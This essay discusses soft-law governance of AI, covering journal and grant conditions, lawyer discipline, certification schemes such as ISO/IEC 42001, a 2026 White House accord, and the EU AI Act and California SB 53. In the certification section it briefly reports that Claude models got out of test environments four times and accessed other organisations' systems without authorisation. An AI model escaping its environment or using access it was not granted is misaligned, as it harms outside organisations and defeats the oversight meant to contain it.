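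The arrangement suits the field. Scientists need papers in leading journals to get jobs and grants, and only a few journals count as leading. An editor can check that a committee approved an experiment without repeating the experiment. Scientists are also more willing to accept the guidelines because scientists wrote them. The society can change its rules quickly, too. In 2021 it replaced its ban on growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days with case-by-case review, while the 14-day limit remained in British law.

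Marchant calls the journals' condition a "powerful incentive" but offers no figures on how much research it changed. The condition also does little about people who do not need to publish in journals. Hundreds of US clinics have sold unproven stem cell treatments directly to patients. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. No journal published his paper about the experiment, but the children had already been born. A Chinese court sent him to prison under hard law.

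### Do AI developers need journals or grants?

Commercial AI developers are more like the clinics than the university laboratories. They earn money from customers and can announce new models on their own websites, so rejection by a journal would do them little harm.

Academic AI researchers need to publish, mostly at conferences. In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest, required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, and in 2021 it replaced this requirement with a checklist. It rejects papers that omit the checklist, but an author may answer "no" to a question and explain why. Reviewers can also refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, and NeurIPS has a code of ethics. But most of the checklist is about disclosure, and researchers do not need a committee's approval before they train a model, so by the time a reviewer objects, the model exists and its makers may already have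 released it.

Journals have more power over products that need scientific evidence. The hospital might refuse to buy the chatbot without a published clinical trial, and medical journals can require reports of such trials to follow CONSORT-AI, a guideline from 2020. This would improve what the company tells doctors, but it would not require the company to employ a pharmacist, because CONSORT-AI covers how to report a trial.

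Grant conditions have an older precedent in genetics. Since 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has published guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different sources. An institution that takes NIH money for this research must follow the guidelines in all of its recombinant DNA projects, including those that someone else pays for, or NIH can withdraw the money. An AI funder could copy this rule to cover a university's privately sponsored projects as well as the ones it funds itself. The rule would not apply to developers funded by investment and sales, which build the most capable models.

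### Lawyers who can lose their licences

Marchant also told Carnegie Council that professional associations could enforce AI guidelines. Linna's article on legal services shows how this could work in a profession that already has binding rules. The American Bar Association publishes model rules of conduct but cannot regulate lawyers itself. States regulate lawyers, usually by adopting the model rules with few changes. They can discipline a lawyer who breaks the rules.

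One of the rules requires competence, and in 2012 the association added a comment that lawyers should keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. By June 2021, 39 jurisdictions had adopted the comment. Linna found little concrete guidance on what competence with AI involves and proposed that soft law could supply it. If a voluntary standard recommended that lawyers test a research tool's error rate before relying on it, a state regulator could treat a lawyer who skipped the test as incompetent. Lawyers would then want test results from vendors, so the standard would also affect companies that bar regulators can't discipline.

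Since then, judges have fined lawyers for filing documents that cited cases invented by AI. The judges relied on duties that lawyers already had, so the fines show that professional discipline can cover the use of AI, but not that it needs an AI standard to do so. This method is also hard to apply to the people who build AI, because most software engineers need no licence. A professional society can expel an engineer for breaking its code of ethics, but the engineer can keep working.

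### Certification and who pays for it

A certifier sends an assessor to audit a company, product or person against a standard. If the audit goes well, the certifier grants a mark that the company can show to customers, insurers and courts. The certifier also has to be willing to withdraw the mark, or companies could stop complying once they had it.

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Certification* that certification can reduce information asymmetry, the gap between what a company knows about its AI and what outsiders know. The hospital, like the insurer in the earlier example, faces this problem if it cannot tell which chatbot companies really employ a pharmacist. A reliable certificate lets an honest company prove that it employs one.

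*AI Certification* also warns of two common failures. A company may display the mark without doing what it stands for, for instance if the pharmacist approves answers without reading them. Or it may fully meet a badly designed standard without making patients safer. Tougher audits would catch the pharmacist but would not improve the standard.

Assessors may also have an incentive to be lenient, since the companies they assess usually choose and pay them. An assessor who fails too many clients may lose them to a less strict competitor. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. This is encouraging, but the state's environmental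 regulator helped to run the experiment and could penalise the factories. A voluntary AI scheme would instead have to persuade companies to give up choosing their auditors.

The best-known certifiable standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, risk assessments and internal audits. Independent bodies certify organisations, typically for three years with yearly checks, and a buyer can simply ask for the certificate. But an organisation can have good procedures and still produce a dangerous model, and a customer might mistake the certificate for a guarantee of safety. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate. By September 2026 it had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and accessed other organisations'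 systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (listed as SpaceX in later reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

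In December the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out. The accord has some parts of a certification scheme but lacks others:

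| Part of the scheme | ISO/IEC 42001 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Published international standard | Minimum internal standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
| Assessor | Independent certification body | External auditor, hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Audit | Initial audit and yearly checks | No completion date |
| Mark | Certificate | None announced |
| Withdrawal | Certification body can withdraw the certificate | None announced |

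The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. An auditor could help write better standards, but would then be checking compliance with standards it had helped write. The auditors will also report to a committee of the company's board. Their findings could help directors who want to find problems, but an insurer or a government buyer could not make a contract depend on them unless the company disclosed them.

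## What are the main objections to relying on soft law, and how good are the replies?

The companies that signed the White House accord could use it to look responsible without changing what they do. Critics call this ethics washing. In the Carnegie Council interview, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, who has written with Marchant on governing AI, asked whether companies could use soft law, or "the illusion of" it, to thwart effective regulation. Marchant answered "absolutely" and said he had seen the same thing with earlier technologies. He thought companies such as Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing firm, had earned the public's distrust.

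Marchant's remedy is Soft Law 2.0, which builds in incentives and checks. An outside auditor, for example, can catch a company that only pretends to follow the standard. But such a company can choose a program without an auditor, and 69% of the programs in the database disclosed no enforcement mechanism. The remedy therefore depends on customers or insurers insisting on a stricter program.

### Does soft law delay legislation?

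Better checks do not resolve the part of Wallach's question about regulation. A company can follow its code and still cite it to legislators as proof that they need not act. The video game publishers did roughly this with their ratings board. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), an introductory guide, reports that many organisations' internal guidance served as an argument against hard law for AI. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a 2019 Google paper as evidence that technology companies still favoured "self- and co-regulatory approaches" at the time.

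Hartzog (2023), a law professor, warned US senators that industry-led measures risked "giving the impression that our rules are sufficient". He considered transparency and ethical principles vital, but too weak to protect people even together. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues called AI ethics "a poor substitute for laws".

Marchant and his co-editors were inconsistent about whether soft law should replace hard law. Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael described soft law as "an interim solution" that was not meant to diminish the need for regulation. But in a companion editorial, Gutierrez and colleagues recommended a flexible approach that "complements or substitutes for hard law". Technology Liberation Front's *AI Governance on the Ground vs on the Books* (2022) complains that heated debates about statutes divert attention from what soft law already does, which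 is the opposite of Hartzog's complaint. In any case, the editors cannot control how lobbyists use a code of conduct, and lobbyists can argue against legislation more convincingly when a code works well than when it plainly fails.

It is hard to tell how much soft law has delayed legislation, because nobody can observe what Congress would have done without it. Europe had plenty of AI soft law and legislated anyway. The American evidence is mixed. In June 2026 the White House issued Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to submit unreleased frontier models (the most capable ones) for government review up to 30 days before they give trusted partners access. As Liu (2026) explains in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, the order also forbids mandatory licensing, so here the government explicitly chose a voluntary scheme over a binding one. But people in AI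 policy immediately called on Congress to make the review compulsory, and the order gave them a worked-out procedure to build on.

### Calo and the laws that already exist

The project's own collection, IEEE Technology and Society's *Special Issue on Soft Law Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes law professor Ryan Calo's *Artificial Intelligence and the Carousel of Soft Law*. The title compares soft law to a ride that goes round in circles. Calo does not want one comprehensive statute either. In Stanford CIS's *Can Government Keep Up with Artificial Intelligence?*, he calls an "omnibus AI law" impossible and says people should ask which assumptions behind existing law and policy AI has broken.

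This is awkward for Marchant, whose case for soft law relies heavily on the difficulty of comprehensive regulation. Legislators can also fix one law at a time. Under negligence law, for example, patients seldom receive compensation for an unexplained decision, but legislators could create a right to an explanation without first defining AI in general. By 2017, Calo's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* had already listed consequential decisions about people among the key policy questions.

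Marchant would not object to such repairs. In his 2019 paper he wrote that narrow regulations "should certainly be pursued", though he thought they would not address most of the problem. He and Calo therefore seem to disagree more about where to put the effort than about what is possible. Marchant's proposal also needs good underlying law, because a court can use a voluntary standard only in a case that the law already allows someone to bring.

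### Who gave them the authority?

Marchant told Carnegie Council that Europeans often object that industry governance lacks democratic legitimacy. Voters cannot remove the engineers who write a technical standard or the insurer who enforces it. Marchant replied that the critics wrongly equate soft law with self-regulation, since governments lead many soft law programs.

Marchant's other reply is that standards bodies have become more open. He chairs the group writing IEEE P2863, a recommended practice for how organisations govern their AI, and people can take part without joining IEEE. When the pandemic moved meetings online, academics, campaigners and people from poorer countries no longer had to pay for travel. He described philosophy students discussing the standard with AI experts from large companies.

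Wider access probably improves the drafts, but it does not give everyone equal influence. A large company can pay an employee to attend every meeting for years, while a student will probably stop attending after graduating. Gutierrez and colleagues summarise a fuller test by Craig Shank, formerly of Microsoft, who looks at whether the right people take part, whether the process is transparent and fair, and whether the result is good. An open standards group could pass this test, but an insurer that writes a condition into a private contract would have trouble with the first two parts.

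Free-market critics worry instead about guidance that is officially voluntary but that agencies treat as law, a problem that government leadership makes worse. A US agency usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments before making a binding rule, but it can issue guidance without these steps. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Limits of ‘Soft Law’ Approach to Tech Regulation*, which raises this objection, concludes that government should rigorously enforce a rule if it is truly necessary and otherwise leave the matter to voluntary groups.

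Driverless cars are an example. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, wrote that an undated slideshow was "essentially all that now guides federal AV policy", but it credited officials with recognising that they could not govern new technologies effectively by older methods. Whether the slideshow looks like sensible flexibility or careless government depends largely on how much pressure companies feel to follow it.

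Indirect enforcement adds to that pressure. If an insurer refuses to cover the chatbot company because it lacks a certificate, the company has no general right to a hearing. It can try another insurer, which is enough protection for many companies. But Marchant's mechanism works best when every insurer demands the same certificate, and in that case an unfair refusal could close the business. He has no complete answer to this. It would be sensible for a program to include an appeals process, but the insurer would still be free to ignore the result.

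### Vague rules and too many of them

An insurer or a hospital needs a standard precise enough for an auditor to check, but in 2019 Marchant thought some vagueness was unavoidable because AI has so many uses and its future is so uncertain. If he was right, this is a serious problem for his proposal, because the uncertainty that prevents legislators from writing precise rules should also make it hard to write precise standards.

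The obvious way to make standards more precise is to narrow them. Nobody can write a precise rule for all AI, but "a pharmacist must check every answer about doses" is clear enough. However, a separate standard for each use would add to the number of standards, which Marchant already considered a problem. He told Carnegie Council that no company could follow "600-something programs".

In 2015 Marchant and Wallach proposed a Governance Coordinating Committee to bring order to all this. It would not write rules or replace the bodies that do. Marchant compared it to the conductor of an orchestra. In the 2019 paper he gave the version for AI seven functions:

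| Function | What the committee would do |
|---|---|
| Information clearinghouse | Collect all significant programs and proposals in one place |
| Monitoring and analysis | Find gaps, overlaps and contradictions |
| Early warning | Point out new problems that no program covers |
| Evaluation | Score programs on their metrics and on whether they meet their goals |
| Stakeholder forum | Give interested groups a place to discuss ideas and write recommendations |
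| Credible intermediary | Give the press, the public and scholars reliable information |
| Convener | Bring groups together to negotiate solutions to neglected problems |

Evaluation matters most for indirect enforcement, because an insurer could choose the standard with the best score. But the committee would have no power to make anyone use its scores, so it would depend on its reputation. Marchant left open the hard questions of who would pay for it, who would work there and how it would remain an "honest broker". If AI companies paid, critics would doubt the scores, and if one government paid, other governments might doubt them too.

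In 2019 Marchant wrote that planning was under way for an international conference that might create a global committee. The organisers planned to hold it in Prague in 2020, but the pandemic disrupted their plans. No standing committee with all seven functions seems to have followed. The project's database served some of the purposes of the clearinghouse, but its coverage ends in 2019. Carnegie Council's *Soft Law in International AI Governance* proposes an international body that could tell states which AI tools had passed testing and certification, which would do part of the committee's work.

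Competition among soft law programs has reduced the confusion without a central coordinator. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a few programs have apparently "won the war", including ISO/IEC 42001 and the OECD principles. Auditors can certify an organisation against at least ISO/IEC 42001. The article also warns of lock-in. Once thousands of companies and their auditors have invested in one standard, they will resist replacing it, and soft law will lose some of the flexibility that Marchant values.

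### Rules that cost money to follow

The objection that Marchant himself raises about profit may be the hardest to answer. Suppose the chatbot company earns $2 million a year by steering patients towards vitamins they do not need, and a voluntary standard forbids this. The insurer will hardly care, because few people sue over a wasted bottle of vitamins. If a hospital makes compliance a condition of a contract that earns the company $500,000 a year, the company does better to lose the contract. Five such hospitals together could change its mind, provided they all set the same condition and checked it. (The figures are invented.)

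Marchant also told Carnegie Council that soft law works better when a company's chief executive supports it and employees have a say, and that an ethics committee may help. These people can make a company give up some profit, but they can leave or change their minds. Google's 2018 AI principles, one of Marchant's early examples of company soft law, ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had written this commitment itself, so it did not need anyone's permission to remove it in February 2025.

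A statute has the advantage of applying to competitors too. If one company stops selling vitamins this way, its rivals may take the business, but if all of them have to stop, none loses ground. Marchant, who worked as a regulatory lawyer for ten years, said that every regulatory program he dealt with had flaws. Some kept out small firms, some had rules for products that no longer existed, and some had more violations than the government could police. These flaws are a good reason to write statutes carefully, but they don't explain how a voluntary rule could overcome a $2 million incentive to ignore it. Marchant accepts that such conflicts will eventually need government regulation.

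### Was comprehensive regulation really not coming?

Marchant's argument for settling for soft law depended on his forecast that nothing better would arrive soon. In 2021 he told Carnegie Council that people propose AI statutes and agencies, but "they never actually get adopted". He expected the United States to add smaller rules over about 15 years.

So far Congress has behaved as Marchant predicted. Liu cites the AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Ed Markey introduced in 2024 and again in December 2025. It would require a risk review before an AI system goes into use, and transparency about AI in areas such as employment, housing and medicine. When Liu wrote in September 2026, the bill was still in committee. Meanwhile, states have passed their own laws, which fits Marchant's forecast that regulation would come piecemeal.

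Marchant correctly expected Europe to be different, but he was too optimistic about the timing. He thought the EU's rules would bind companies in two or three years. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August 2026. Legislators added most of those duties during the negotiations, because the original proposal barely covered such models. The pacing problem therefore affected even Europe. But the Commission can now evaluate these models and fine their providers, so a slow legislature can still produce a comprehensive law.

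### How soft law hardens

Marchant argued in 2019 that soft law can be a transitional phase that gradually "hardens" into regulation. BIICL's *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance* similarly calls soft law a "living laboratory", where people test ideas such as algorithmic audits before legislators adopt them. Marchant's early example was a 2018 California resolution supporting the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which came from a conference of AI researchers. The example is weak because the resolution did not oblige anyone to follow the principles.

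The AI Act is a much better one. It sets fairly general requirements for high-risk systems and leaves the technical detail to European standards bodies. Once the Commission has formally accepted a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but then it has to show that the method is good enough.

A code of practice does a similar job for general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, still have the same duties under the Act and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

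California took a different approach in SB 53, in force since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice. Several developers had already published such documents voluntarily, but the state attorney general can now seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation.

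Marchant's plan for the FTC depended on companies choosing to make a promise. SB 53 closes that gap by making the promise compulsory. But developers still choose most of what they promise, and they can weaken it later if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. The $1 million penalty is also small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, it is 0.2% of that revenue, while the AI Act's maximum is at least 3%.

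Liu compares two older American programs to explain why some soft law hardens and some does not. NIST published its Cybersecurity Framework in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2016 federal officials reorganised agencies' annual security audits around it, and in 2017 an executive order told agencies to use it. The White House budget office could cut the technology budget of an agency that did badly. The framework then spread to contractors and into state laws such as Ohio's, which provides a defence in lawsuits over data breaches. An article in the project's special issue had already suggested that NIST do the same for standards on bias.

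The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights also began as a voluntary framework, in 2012, and a draft statute followed in 2015. Industry thought the draft too strict, privacy groups thought it full of loopholes, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu explains the difference by arguing that the government controlled its own agencies' budgets and could set terms for its contractors, but had no similar power over Facebook or Google as collectors of personal data. She thinks AI is closer to cybersecurity because the government buys so much of it. Her comparison may be too hopeful, since the Cybersecurity Framework is still voluntary for most private companies, and a developer can sell to consumers without selling to the government.

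Marchant and Gutierrez continued to defend soft law as these statutes approached. They called it "an agile and effective governance approach" in the subtitle of their 2023 article *Soft law 2.0*. In October 2025 Gutierrez spoke with Shankar (2025) on the *AI Governance Podcast* about how hard and soft law work together.

Events support the view that soft law and regulation work together, and Marchant correctly predicted that soft law would feed into regulation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules on high-risk systems, partly because the standards supporting them were late. But it was legislators, not insurers, journals or funders, who turned the code of practice and the safety frameworks into obligations. In California, developers had been free to abandon their frameworks until the statute took effect.
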